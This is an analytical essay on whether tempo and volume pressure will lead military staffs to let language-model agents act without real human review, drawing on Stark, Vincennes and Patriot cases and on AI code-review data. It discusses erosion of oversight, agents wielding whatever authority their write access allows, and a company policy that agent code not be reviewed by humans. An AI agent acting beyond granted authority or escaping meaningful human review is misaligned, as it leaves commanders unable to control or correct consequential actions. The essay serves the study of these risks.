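# Will tempo pressure push language-model staff agents into autonomous execution?

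## What is a language-model staff agent, and when would it be acting on its own?

A military staff is the group of officers and specialists who gather information for a commander, draw up plans, and turn the commander's decisions into orders. Armed forces have begun to give parts of this work to large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A staff agent is a language model that does staff work using tools, a memory and a task loop.

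Some weapons that defend ships and bases already fire at incoming missiles without waiting for a person, because a person could not decide in time. Staff agents sort reports, propose targets, move sensors and write orders, but they do not fire weapons, so it takes some care to say when they are acting on their own.

### What a staff does

The commander frames the problem, accepts the risk and signs the order. The staff keeps the estimates current, compares options and writes everything down in a form units can follow. ARSOF History's *The General Staff System* lists the US Army's numbered staff sections as 1 for personnel, 2 for intelligence, 3 for operations and 4 for logistics. A letter before the number gives the level, with S for a brigade or smaller, G for a division or larger, and J for a headquarters that combines several services. In Defense One's *AI is about to reshape command structures*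 (2025), Benjamin Jensen, a strategy scholar and Army reserve officer, argued that Napoleon would still recognise this arrangement, though headquarters have grown considerably since his time.

*Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual on targeting, since revised, assigns each staff section a role. The J-2 sets priorities for collecting and analysing intelligence, the J-3 runs operations, the J-4 works out what supplies and infrastructure those operations need, and the J-5 plans further ahead. The J-3 normally also organises a cell for fires, meaning attacks by artillery, aircraft, missiles and similar weapons. A military lawyer advises on the law of war and on the rules of engagement, the orders that govern when troops may use force.

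Heads of staff sections are not commanders, but with authorisation they may issue orders in the commander's name, as the U.S. Institute of Peace's *Guide for Participants in Peace, Stability, and Relief Operations* notes. So commanders have long delegated to their staffs, and a unit may well receive an order that its commander never read, but until now some officer had read it.

### From finding a target to striking it

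Soldiers call the steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result the kill chain. The Joint Chiefs of Staff list six:

- Find: sensors pick up something that might be a target.
- Fix: analysts identify it and pin down where it is.
- Track: sensors stay on it. If they lose it, the staff will probably have to fix it again, and perhaps find it again.
- Target: the staff checks it against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, estimates the harm to civilians, and matches a weapon to it. Someone with the authority then decides.
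- Engage: the order goes out and a unit carries it out.
- Assess: the staff works out what the attack did and whether to repeat it.

Finding, fixing, tracking and assessing mostly require sensors and analysts, while targeting and engaging require decisions. The steps can overlap, and an aircraft with both cameras and weapons may carry out nearly all of them by itself.

How long the chain takes depends on the kind of targeting. Deliberate targeting deals with targets the staff knows about in advance. A component of the force submits a target nomination, a proposal to consider attacking a particular person, object or place. Analysts build a file on the target, and it competes for a place on a ranked list that goes to the commander for approval. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that appear or move during current operations, usually within the present 24 hours. The staff must make the same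 legal and practical checks in much less time. For the most fleeting targets, the Joint Chiefs of Staff advise coordinating and deciding as much as possible beforehand, so that whoever is on the scene can apply the commander's guidance without asking again.

### How an agent works

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the model, which interprets text and selects actions, from the agent, which is the model plus the software around it. The deployed system also includes other agents, the human operators and the organisation they work in.

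An agent usually starts work when an operator types or speaks a goal in ordinary language. A control program, called the orchestrator, passes the goal to the model along with anything saved in memory from earlier work. The model breaks the goal into subtasks and selects a tool for the first one, such as a database query, a route calculation or a request to a sensor. The software runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which selects the next step. This repeats until the goal is met or the agent asks a person a question. The orchestrator can also pass subtasks to other agents, such as one for supply and another for strike options.

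A plain chatbot only responds to a question with text, and nothing else happens until somebody reads the text and acts on it. An agent's output can be an instruction to another machine, and the agent's next output builds on the result.

Older command software could also send instructions to machines. Davidovic (2026) argues in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* that language-model agents differ in where their goals come from. Programmers of the older systems had to anticipate each condition, such as raising an alert when something crosses a perimeter or a battery runs low. A commander could not tell such a system, halfway through an operation, that there might be a hostage in one of several trucks and that it should work out which. A language-model agent can take that sentence as a goal and search the camera feeds for, say, a patch of blue that matches the hostage's clothes. Davidovic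 says it is unclear how far armed forces have got with such agents.

She also concludes that, while older software has code that fixes when the machine must ask a person, an agent asks when the model's output says to, and the model has to interpret even a written rule about asking. I think this is too strong if she means that nothing outside the model can enforce such a requirement. Richard and colleagues describe ordinary checking programs that sit between the model and its tools and block any listed type of action that lacks authorisation. These programs work regardless of how the model interprets a rule, provided that someone has listed the right actions.

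An agent's tool permissions matter as much as its reasoning ability. Write access is the technical ability to change orders, taskings or data in live systems, rather than only read them. Without it, an agent can propose changes but not make them. Richard and colleagues warn that an agent with write access exercises whatever authority its tools enable, whether or not a commander granted that authority.

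### A ladder of authority

The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces autonomy scales back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for remotely operated undersea equipment. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, sort agents by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. They treat autonomy as a design choice, separate from capability. Designers can require a very capable model to ask before every step, or let a mediocre one run unattended. A better model therefore gains autonomy only if people grant it.

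For staff work it helps to sort by what has to happen before an output takes effect.

| The agent... | Before anything changes... | Usual term |
|---|---|---|
| informs | a person works out what to do and orders it | in the loop |
| recommends | a person chooses an option and writes the order | in the loop |
| drafts an order ready to send | a person approves the draft | in the loop |
| acts unless stopped | a person has a chance to object | on the loop |
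| acts and reports | nothing further; a person learns of it afterwards | out of the loop |

The terms in the last column come from the debate about weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a weapon with a human in the loop engages only targets that a person has selected. If the human is on the loop, an operator can monitor and halt an engagement. If the human is out of the loop, the weapon selects and engages targets without further human intervention. These terms don't quite fit a staff agent, because its action may be changing a tasking or adding a database entry.

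Some military staffs already use AI to draft orders. Three captains of the 101st Airborne Division described one case from an exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana, in a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute. Their plans officer talked through a defensive operation for twenty minutes, and half an hour later an AI tool had turned the transcript into a first draft of a brigade order. During the exercise, the section chiefs caught wrong unit designations, invented names for control measures, and travel times off by thirty to sixty minutes. The staff did not let AI authorise fires or sign orders.

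The big step on the ladder is from drafting to acting unless stopped. After that step, if an officer is busy and does not respond, the action goes ahead instead of remaining a draft.

### One vehicle and one drone

Suppose an agent monitors a camera that covers a suspected rocket store. A lorry drives out, and in two minutes it will enter a wood, where the camera can't see it. The nearest unarmed surveillance drone is watching a bridge for another unit. Either a person or the agent has to decide whether to divert the drone to follow the lorry.

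If the agent informs, it shows an alert that one lorry is heading north. The intelligence officer then has to find out which drones are nearby, decide whether the lorry matters more than the bridge, and call the drone's operators. All of this may take more than two minutes.

If the agent recommends, it has already checked positions and fuel. It gives the officer two options: move the drone from the bridge, which would leave the bridge unwatched for forty minutes, or send another drone, which will arrive too late to catch the lorry before the wood. The officer still chooses, but from the agent's list. That list omits asking a ground patrol to watch the far side of the wood, which might have been a better idea. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) places the first narrowing of judgment at about this level, because the options frame the problem before the person starts to think about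 it.

If the agent drafts the tasking, the officer receives it complete, with the route, altitude and new priority filled in, and presses a button to approve it. To review it properly, the officer has to ask what the other unit wanted with the bridge.

If the agent acts unless stopped, the officer sees a notice that the drone will leave in twenty seconds, with a button to cancel. The agent now needs write access to the tasking system. If it acts and reports, the drone is already on its way when the officer reads the log. The officer can send it back, but will have missed what happened at the bridge in the meantime.

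The stakes of an agent's decision depend on the situation as well as the type of action. Moving a drone involves no firing, and a wasted flight usually does little harm, which is a fair argument for letting an agent do it on its own. Feng and colleagues think high autonomy suits work with many such low-stakes decisions. But moving a drone off a bridge is trivial only if the bridge is empty, and not if a friendly convoy is about to cross it. Richard and colleagues give the example of an agent that proposes to reassign two units, a maintenance unit moving between support areas and a unit screening the main attack an hour before it starts. A rule about "reassigning units" would treat both proposals the same way.

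The move also affects later decisions. If the drone follows the lorry to a farmhouse, the farmhouse may be nominated as a target. Davidovic argues that gathering and combining data often explains why a force struck one target and not another, so a person who judges only the final strike enters the process late. One can accept this point about the drone without accepting her conclusion that such agents have no justifiable place in this part of the kill chain.

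### Delegation on paper and in practice

An agent can come to carry out actions on its own in two ways. One is delegation on paper, which is written authority to act without approval of each action. For example, a commander might sign an instruction that lets the agent move unarmed drones within a set area for up to half an hour. Anyone with access can read the instruction, argue about its limits and withdraw it.

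An officer can delegate decisions to an agent in practice without any written authorization, by approving its drafts without reading them. Suppose one officer with no other duties receives sixty taskings an hour. The review time, or time available per item, is one minute, which is too short to check what the other unit wanted with the bridge. If the officer approves every item anyway, the log will still show sixty human approvals.

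Both cases are autonomous execution, meaning that an agent's output takes effect without a person having judged that particular output. When an officer approves an agent's draft unread, it may be that no one has judged it, whereas a commander who signs a human staff's order unread is relying on an officer who did.

Richard and colleagues use a constructed scenario, not measurements, to describe how this could happen in a system that continuously reassigns units. The agent's rate of production, not the size of the staff, determines how many items each officer must handle, and once officers approve nearly everything, the system in effect decides. They also note that approval rates rise both when approval becomes routine and when the agent gets better. An officer who approves 99 drafts in 100 may therefore have stopped reading them or may have read them and found 99 good. Telling which requires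 a record of what officers reject and why.

Either route can occur without the other. A force could forbid its agents to act without approval, yet have reviewers so overloaded that they approve most of the agents' output without judging it. Another could give an agent written authority over a few drones, reserve all other decisions for its officers, and give them enough time to read what the agent proposes. The first force would look more cautious to someone who read only the written rules.

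## Why did point defence weapons come to fire without waiting for a person?

For decades armed forces have accepted that some point defence weapons, which protect one ship, base or site against incoming fire, can shoot on their own. The usual explanation is that a person is too slow. That is true in the last seconds of an attack, but crews who had an automatic mode often left it off, and some who trusted the machine shot down aircraft from their own side.

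### How long a crew has

A ship's radar can't see a missile that is still below the horizon. Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines while the sea curves away beneath them, so a missile skimming the waves stays hidden until it is fairly close. It comes into view at a distance of roughly

distance in km ≈ 4.12 × (√antenna height + √missile height),

with both heights in metres. For an antenna 20 m above the sea and a missile at 5 m, that is 4.12 × (4.47 + 2.24), or about 28 km. A missile flying at 300 m/s, a little below the speed of sound, covers the distance in about 90 seconds. At 800 m/s it needs only 35.

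The crew doesn't get all of that time. Suppose the radar needs ten seconds to establish a steady track and the operators need another ten to identify the object.

| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 800 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| From horizon to ship | 92 s | 35 s |
| Left after tracking and classifying | 72 s | 15 s |
| Within a gun's reach of 1.6 km | 5 s | 2 s |

The last row uses the range of Phalanx, a radar-controlled gun that the US Navy fits to ships as a last line of defence. It fires 3,000 rounds a minute at missiles that come within about a mile, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Investigators Focusing on Stark's Failure to Detect Missile*. It can fire about 270 rounds at the slower missile if it starts at once. If an officer takes four seconds to approve firing, there is no time left to fire most of them.

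Doubling the antenna's height to 40 m adds less than 8 km of detection range, which gives only about 25 seconds more warning of the slower missile. A radar aircraft can detect targets much further away, so a crew may know about an approaching bomber many minutes before it launches anything.

Seventy-two seconds is enough for a trained officer to approve one shot, but if eight missiles arrive together, the officer has nine seconds for each. Even people who distrust automation tend to accept it for this kind of saturation attack. One of them is John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who worked on the Patriot air defence system for more than 35 years. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he writes that large numbers of incoming ballistic missiles could overwhelm operators who had to approve each shot or who supervised the machine too closely.

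Ballistic missiles come down from above, so the horizon matters less, but defenders still have little time. Course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) give flight times from launch of three to four minutes for one Iraqi missile that Patriot faced and six to seven minutes for another.

### Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot

Phalanx automates one short task. In automatic mode it searches, tracks, aims and fires. In manual mode a person must give the command to fire, and in stand-by the gun has power but is not ready to engage. The captain decides which mode the ship should normally use, and the officers and technicians on watch switch between modes.

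Aegis, the combat system of US cruisers and destroyers, covers a much wider area. It tracks many targets at once, shares the data with other ships and guides the ship's missiles. The crew controls how much it does on its own by enabling stored rules, which the Navy calls doctrine. At the most automatic setting, the ship can fire at any track that fits the rules. At other settings the captain decides, as on one cruiser in 1988, where the captain turned a key to fire.

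Patriot launches missiles, called interceptors, from the ground at aircraft and ballistic missiles. Its software classifies each radar track, for example as an aircraft or a missile. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises it, whereas in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Operators can also abort an interceptor in flight.

Hawley traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Almost anything Safeguard detected coming in would have been a target. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among airliners and friendly jets, and the Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to it because they had to stop Iraqi Scud missiles, and Hawley considers intercepting them too complex and too fast for a person to take part in directly. After the war, the Army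 was very pleased with Patriot and began to rely on the mode, although Hawley warned against this in 1992.

### A gun that nobody switched on

On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi fighter fired two Exocet missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 of the crew. The ship's Phalanx gun never fired. The Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says* reported that Captain Glenn Brindel normally kept it in manual because in automatic it might shoot at harmless low-flying aircraft. He said the crew was switching it to automatic when the first missile hit.

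The formal investigation, which the Department of the Navy (2018) released with large parts blacked out, contradicts him. It found that the gun was in stand-by throughout the attack and that nobody had switched it even to manual. According to a third account, a U.S. Naval Institute timeline, the crew put the gun in stand-by about a minute before impact. The gun was not in automatic in any of the three accounts.

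The crew had plenty of time until near the end. They first detected the fighter at 20:58, and the missiles hit at 21:09. The officer running the watch assumed it would fly past, and his team prepared to collect data for a routine report. At 21:03 a petty officer asked to radio a warning and was told to wait. The gun's operator had gone to the toilet at about 20:50. The fighter turned towards the ship at 21:05, but nobody noticed for about two minutes, and by then the first missile was probably on its way.

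The Navy's investigators concluded that the ship's combat system could have defended her "if properly employed", and blamed failures of command, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*. A commentator in the Los Angeles Times (1987) drew the opposite lesson, arguing that Brindel would have been derelict to leave Phalanx in automatic mode with so many friendly aircraft nearby.

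Both may be right. Although the crew had only seconds to decide whether to fire, they had eleven minutes to decide whether to put the gun in automatic mode. An automatic gun can save a ship only if someone has already judged the threat serious enough to switch it on, and the Stark's officers misjudged the threat.

### An airliner that a captain took for a fighter

After the attack on the Stark, US commanders in the Gulf received revised rules of engagement making clear that they did not have to wait to be shot at. Just over a year later, on 3 July 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 with about 290 people on board.

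The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) reconstructs the shootdown from the Vincennes's data tapes. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from a joint civil and military airfield. Seven minutes and five seconds passed between the first detection of the airliner and the decision to fire. The captain, Will Rogers, learned of a possible threat about four minutes before he decided, and had less than a minute for the decision itself.

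Early on, an operator picked up a single identification signal of a kind that Iranian F-14 fighters used. It may have come from a military aircraft on the ground. He announced an F-14, and the crew kept that identification. Another operator then reported several times that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, although the tapes show it was climbing steadily. The officer advising Rogers passed this on without checking the readout in front of him. The large screens that Rogers used could not show altitude in real time. A medical analysis in the investigation attributed the error to "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack reject data that don't fit.

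The crew's errors do not show that the machine should have decided, even though its sensors were right. Aegis could not tell what type of aircraft it was tracking, and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted that this remained a matter for human judgment. Under standing guidance in the Gulf, crews were to label all tracks from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", which the regional commander afterwards ordered corrected. An automatic firing rule that relied on this label would have counted the airliner as hostile from take-off. Rogers at least held fire at 20 nautical miles, against advice, because the ship had detected no electronic emissions from the aircraft.

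Crowe judged that Rogers had acted reasonably and that Iran was mainly responsible. He recommended better displays, including one to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The rules required a person to make the decision, and Rogers did, but one minute was too short for him to find out that his staff had misread the screen.

### Patriot in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) lists these as two of only eleven engagements by US units. The other nine were against ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged that eight of the nine succeeded and the ninth probably did. None of the ballistic missiles did any damage, and the board called the missile defence a substantial success.

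A crew approved the shot at the Tornado. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that the aircraft was descending towards its base in Kuwait when Patriot classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The software's criteria covered many such missiles from around the world, and a descending jet fitted them. The Tornado did not answer the battery's electronic identification request, probably because of a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery also lacked the codes for a second, simpler identification check. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew saw little of the wider air picture.

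The crew had about a minute to decide whether to engage what looked like a missile coming straight at them. US Central Command found that they had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry found that if the crew had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. Patriot's misclassification had created the urgency, and the crew had no way of knowing that.

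After this loss, commanders wanted another check before each shot. They left Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so none could fire until someone returned it to ready. Then radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer only meant to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries below him were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile, and the interceptor's seeker found the F/A-18 instead.

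The Defense Science Board described Patriot's operating protocol as largely automatic, with operators trained to trust the software. It thought this design suited heavy missile attacks, but the war brought nine enemy missiles and some 41,000 coalition sorties, or more than 4,000 sorties for each missile. The board estimated that the roughly 60 Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Even if the system mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile only once in a million observations, a few such errors would be likely.

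Training made this worse. The Army admitted in a briefing, quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), that Patriot officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for twelve years and lost some of their skill at tracking everything else in the air. Hawley's 2007 report describes a culture of "trusting the system without question" and says that the Army drifted from manual control to supervising a machine. He later concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic.

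### Pulling back from automatic

The Defense Science Board recommended more operator oversight and control, with changes to software, displays and training. The Army added checks to the chain of command for engagements and taught operators how to question a classification. Hawley gives the Army most credit for accepting that the system is not always right, but says training remained too short.

The Air Force, which controls Patriot units in operations, went further. After the second loss, it barred them from firing even in self-defence unless its own controllers approved each shot. Hawley objects that ballistic missiles often leave too little time to get approval, so the order effectively removed Patriot from combat. No more missiles came during the war, so the restriction was never tested. Similar limits were still in place when he wrote in 2017.

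Forces have also held back from full autonomy with newer weapons. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* cites the Altius, an attack drone that can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself. According to a 2023 interview with its maker's chief executive, an operator still decides whether it attacks. The drone hunts for targets rather than stopping missiles seconds from impact, so its users lose less by waiting than a ship's crew would.

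### What the US directive allows

The main US policy on such weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which the White House ordered the Pentagon to update in 2026. Autonomous weapons normally need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The directive exempts some weapons from this review, including those for local defence "to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks".

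Those words come with several conditions. An operator must supervise the weapon. It may select and engage only materiel targets, meaning objects such as missiles and aircraft rather than people. It must defend a fixed installation, vehicle, ship or other platform with personnel present.

The exemption removes only the senior review. These weapons must still go through the ordinary approval process, pass realistic tests and allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Trained operators must have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The wording does not require a person to approve each shot.

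The allowance has grown since the Department of Defense's 2012 directive, which covered only the static defence of manned installations and the onboard defence of manned platforms. The 2023 version adds networked defence, so the weapon no longer has to be at the place it protects. A separate exemption now covers supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and uncrewed vessels, which extends the allowance from protecting people to protecting equipment as well. This exemption does not require a time-critical or saturation attack, so it applies even when a person would have time to decide whether to fire.

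### The conditions that made it acceptable

Five conditions recur in these cases and in the directive:

- A person has no time to decide. This holds for a fast missile close to the ship, or for many missiles at once. It did not hold for most of the eleven minutes on the Stark.
- The target belongs to a narrow class that a machine can recognise. A small object flying fast and low straight at a ship is fairly distinctive. An airliner climbing out of a shared airfield is not, and Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were broad enough to include a Tornado.
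- The weapon acts within a bounded area. Phalanx reaches about a mile, so a mistake can hit only what has come very close. Patriot and Aegis reach much further, into airspace that other people use.
- Delay is likely to be fatal. The MIT slides compare thousands of possible deaths from a missed missile with fewer than ten from shooting down a friendly aircraft. On those figures firing early looks sensible, but the second figure assumes a military aircraft. Flight 655 carried 290 people.
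- A person switches the mode on and off. This person can take account of things that the machine does not know, such as whether friendly aircraft are due, but must know which mode the weapon is in. The officer who ordered the launchers to ready apparently did not.

Militaries automate these weapons because there is little time to act and delay is dangerous. The narrow target class, the bounded area and the switch keep mistakes rare enough to tolerate. These safeguards depend on the surroundings as well as the weapon, so they can weaken without anyone changing a setting. For example, the automatic mode that Patriot crews used against Scuds in 1991 was still available in 2003, when they faced nine missiles and many friendly aircraft were in the air.

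## Does staff work face the same pressure of time?

Some staff work has deadlines as hard as the one set by a missile in flight, after which any decision comes too late. Much of the rest could wait an hour or a day, but there is more of it than the available people can check. Either kind of pressure can lead an officer to approve an agent's draft without reading it, though a commander can usually do more about volume than about a deadline.

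### Deadlines and volume

The lorry in the earlier example would have reached the wood in two minutes whether or not anyone had decided about the drone. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) describes a similar moment in targeting, when aircraft have minutes of fuel left and an AI highlights a single building. Command posts also face deadlines. An enemy who locates one can shell it, so the staff must then finish or abandon their work before moving.

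Volume pressure comes from the number of items. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps helped develop the Maven Smart System, software that highlights possible targets in images and passes strike requests up the chain of command. In exercises, a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Army leaders hope that firing units will one day make a thousand good decisions an hour, counting decisions to dismiss a target as well as decisions to strike. If 20 people divided those decisions among themselves, each person would have 72 seconds per decision, compared with two hours in a staff of 2,000.

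One difference between the two pressures is whether more people would help. A second officer is no use when a missile is within range of a ship's gun and five seconds remain, but halves the load when 300 target files are waiting for Thursday's list.

By this test, point defence is mainly a deadline problem, even in saturation attacks, which the Department of Defense's exemption also covers. Eight missiles arriving together give an officer more to decide, but they arrive within about a minute, so nobody can send for help. A staff's backlog often builds up over a day or more, which leaves time to bring in reviewers, put off less urgent items or tell the agents to submit fewer.

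A staff has a good deal of control over how many drafts its own agents produce, whereas a ship's crew can't decide how many missiles the enemy fires at it. But the staff may not use that control. *A Digitized, Efficient Model of War* (Barrett-Taylor and Wilde, 2025) quotes the military historian Martin van Creveld on an earlier case, in which armed forces adopted computers because they had so much information to manage, and the computers then led to a huge further increase in it.

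Dynamic targeting often combines the two pressures, as does battle management, the work of matching aircraft and weapons to tasks as a fight develops. Elizabeth Frost, who leads battle management research at the Air Force Research Laboratory, said that operators have to absorb "vast amounts of complex data" and set priorities "under intense time pressure" (Edwards, 2026, *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*).

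### How the person becomes the bottleneck

Suppose a staff takes 60 minutes to turn a report into an order, with 50 spent preparing the order and 10 on an officer's review. Agents then take over the preparation. These figures are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any process with a fast step and a slow one.

| | Preparation | Review | Whole cycle | Review as share of cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
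| People do everything | 50 min | 10 min | 60 min | 17% |
| Agents prepare | 1 min | 10 min | 11 min | 91% |
| Agents prepare twice as fast | 0.5 min | 10 min | 10.5 min | 95% |
| Agents prepare, officer reviews in half the time | 1 min | 5 min | 6 min | 83% |

The officer's review takes 10 minutes in both rows, but in the second row the whole cycle takes only 11. Doubling the agents' speed again would save 30 seconds, while halving her review time would save five minutes, so anyone who wants a faster cycle will start with the review.

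A minute of preparation is plausible. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that in a 2025 Air Force experiment called DASH-2, people produced three plans of attack in about 16 minutes and AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds. The AI tools therefore produced about 400 times as many plans per minute.

Software companies reached this point before armies did, because language models write code quickly and colleagues have traditionally read each change before it goes live. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites data from the analytics company Faros AI on more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more code changes, but the time spent on review rose by 91%. The paper explains this with Eliyahu Goldratt's theory of constraints, which holds that speeding up one step does not raise total output if a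 different step is the bottleneck.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed a company whose management had ordered its developers to double their output with AI. The share of changes reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19% to 84%. People did not review any faster, and the company kept pace by letting more changes skip human review.

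Quality did not suddenly drop at this company, which is evidence that less human review does not always mean more mistakes. This evidence applies only partly to military staffs, because a company can test code before release and reverse a bad change afterwards. A staff can do something similar with a supply schedule but not with a strike.

Whether people review a change seems to depend more on how many changes there are than on whether an AI wrote it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI research projects on GitHub. AI-assisted changes got human review somewhat less often than others, but the gap disappeared once the analysis weighted contributors equally. Among people who ran fleets of agents, the share of changes with a human review fell below 30%. It was already only about 50% for the same group in early 2024, before such tools were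 in use.

### How long a reviewer has for each item

A simple formula gives the average time available:

review time = reviewers × working minutes ÷ items

Suppose a headquarters staffs six review posts around the clock, and whoever is on duty spends 70% of the time reviewing. (These figures are also invented.) That provides about 6,050 minutes of review a day, or about 25 minutes per item if there are 240 items. If agents raise the number of items to 2,400 a day, each gets about two and a half minutes.

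To get back to 25 minutes, the headquarters would need 60 posts, or 180 people a day on eight-hour shifts. Alternatively, it could limit the agents to 240 items. Both options give up some of what the agents were supposed to save.

Review time per item can also fall far below the daily average when many items arrive at once. If 60 of the original 240 items arrive in a single hour, during an enemy attack, the six posts have about 250 minutes of review time in that hour, or about four minutes an item, even though the daily average is still 25. Some of those items will be urgent, so a headquarters with enough reviewers for the day can still have too few to meet a deadline.

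The time needed depends on the item. Two and a half minutes may be plenty for a routine fuel delivery, but nobody can check in that time whether the people in a building are the ones the file describes.

Agents can also produce more options for each decision. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that in DASH-2, two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. At about 300 solutions per problem, an officer who spent a minute on each would need five hours for a single problem. In practice the officer would look at only a few near the top, so whatever ranked the solutions would have rejected the rest.

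Hill and Gerras (2024), who teach at the US Army War College, predict in *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory* that officers who cannot slow the "decision clock" will improvise, because asking for help fails when everyone is overloaded and military culture discourages giving up. Officers may approve recommendations in bundles, accept them without the required scrutiny, or change the system's settings without permission, for example to let it handle more decisions by itself. In the formula, bundling and changing the settings reduce the number of items in front of the officer, and skipping the scrutiny reduces the time each one takes, but none of these adds any judgement.

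Most of this delegation would happen informally, but some software companies have made it explicit policy. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes the instructions that one company, StrongDM, gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Other developers insist that a person must remain accountable at every step, and the disagreement is unresolved.

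### Why each side speeds up

A headquarters without an opponent could let its backlog wait, but in war the other side may act first. Suppose an enemy rocket launcher stays in place for 20 minutes after firing. A staff that needs 60 minutes to order a strike will be too late. With agents, the staff needs only 11 minutes and can strike in time, until the launcher's crew learns to leave after eight. The officer's review alone takes ten minutes, so no improvement in the agents will be enough. The staff must either shorten the review or look for fixed targets.

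The crew may start leaving early before it has lost a launcher, because it has heard that the other side has bought agents. Each side is responding to what it expects, and neither can see whether the other's officers still read what they sign. A commander who believes that the enemy has stopped reviewing will feel slow, even if the belief is wrong. Both sides might prefer that everyone keep reviewing, but each fears being the only one that does.

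Advocates of faster command think this pressure will decide wars. In *Algorithmic Speed and the Future of Lethality*, Watson (2026) argues that the advantage is moving from explosive power to the tempo of decisions. In *Beyond Linear Planning*, the Finnish officers Liikola and Blomvall (2025) define tempo as speed combined with unpredictability. A force that changes its plan quickly can surprise an opponent that is still following its own earlier plan. The officers warn that human-centred decision-making may become a limiting factor if staffs keep their old methods.

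In *Agentic Warfare Is Here. Will America Be the First Mover?*, Jensen, Tadross and Strohmeyer (2025) expect agents to far outperform the 24- to 72-hour decision cycles of Western headquarters. They think an opponent that adopted agents first could eventually gain an irreversible lead. They acknowledge that two of them are executives at Scale AI, which sells AI to the Pentagon. They say planning at machine speed can still have a human on the loop, and they do not call for removing people from the process.

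Lacey (2026), in *Humanity's Last Order*, goes much further. He predicts that AI will entirely control at least the decisive early battles of wars after 2030, and that any force that keeps people in the loop, or even on it, will lose. He says Maven made targeting five times faster and that adding Anthropic's Claude made it another ten times faster. His prediction depends on artificial general intelligence, meaning models that do every cognitive task at least as well as people. He expects it by 2035 at the latest. If he is right about the models, a human reviewer would add delay without improving the decision. Hill and Gerras reach a similar conclusion without assuming models that capable. They consider lethal AI that decides without people "probably inevitable", because human approval will slow fast kill chains and the ways officers cope with the pace will degrade the decisions anyway.

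The case for agents is stronger than the case for removing the reviewer. If a 48-hour planning cycle includes two hours of review (another invented figure) and agents cut the other 46 hours to one, the cycle takes three hours. The staff then plans 16 times as fast and keeps its review. Dropping the review would save two more hours, which matters if the enemy can do something decisive in that time, as the rocket crew can in a few minutes, but much less if the enemy also takes a day to move a brigade.

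### When speed is not the limit

Goldratt's point also applies when the bottleneck is outside the headquarters. Suppose a force has aircraft and munitions for 40 strikes a day, and its agents nominate 240 targets. Approving all 240 faster doesn't let the force carry out more than 40 a day. An order that is ready in 11 minutes will still wait for hours if low cloud covers the area until morning, or if a minister must approve any attack near a border and will take six hours to answer.

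Such limits can leave more time for review. If the officers in the six posts from the earlier example had to examine only the 40 targets that the force could strike, they would have two and a half hours for each. But if an agent picks those 40 by ranking all 240 targets, and nobody looks at the 200 it left out, the officers leave the choice of targets to the agent, however carefully they examine each strike.

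Barrett-Taylor and Wilde doubt that efficient targeting wins wars. They wrote in June 2025 that it had not made Russia's defences collapse or Hamas surrender. This is good evidence that a faster kill chain is not enough to win. It is weaker evidence that speed is useless, because nobody knows how the same armies would have done with slower targeting, and speed can help a force in battle even if it doesn't win the war.

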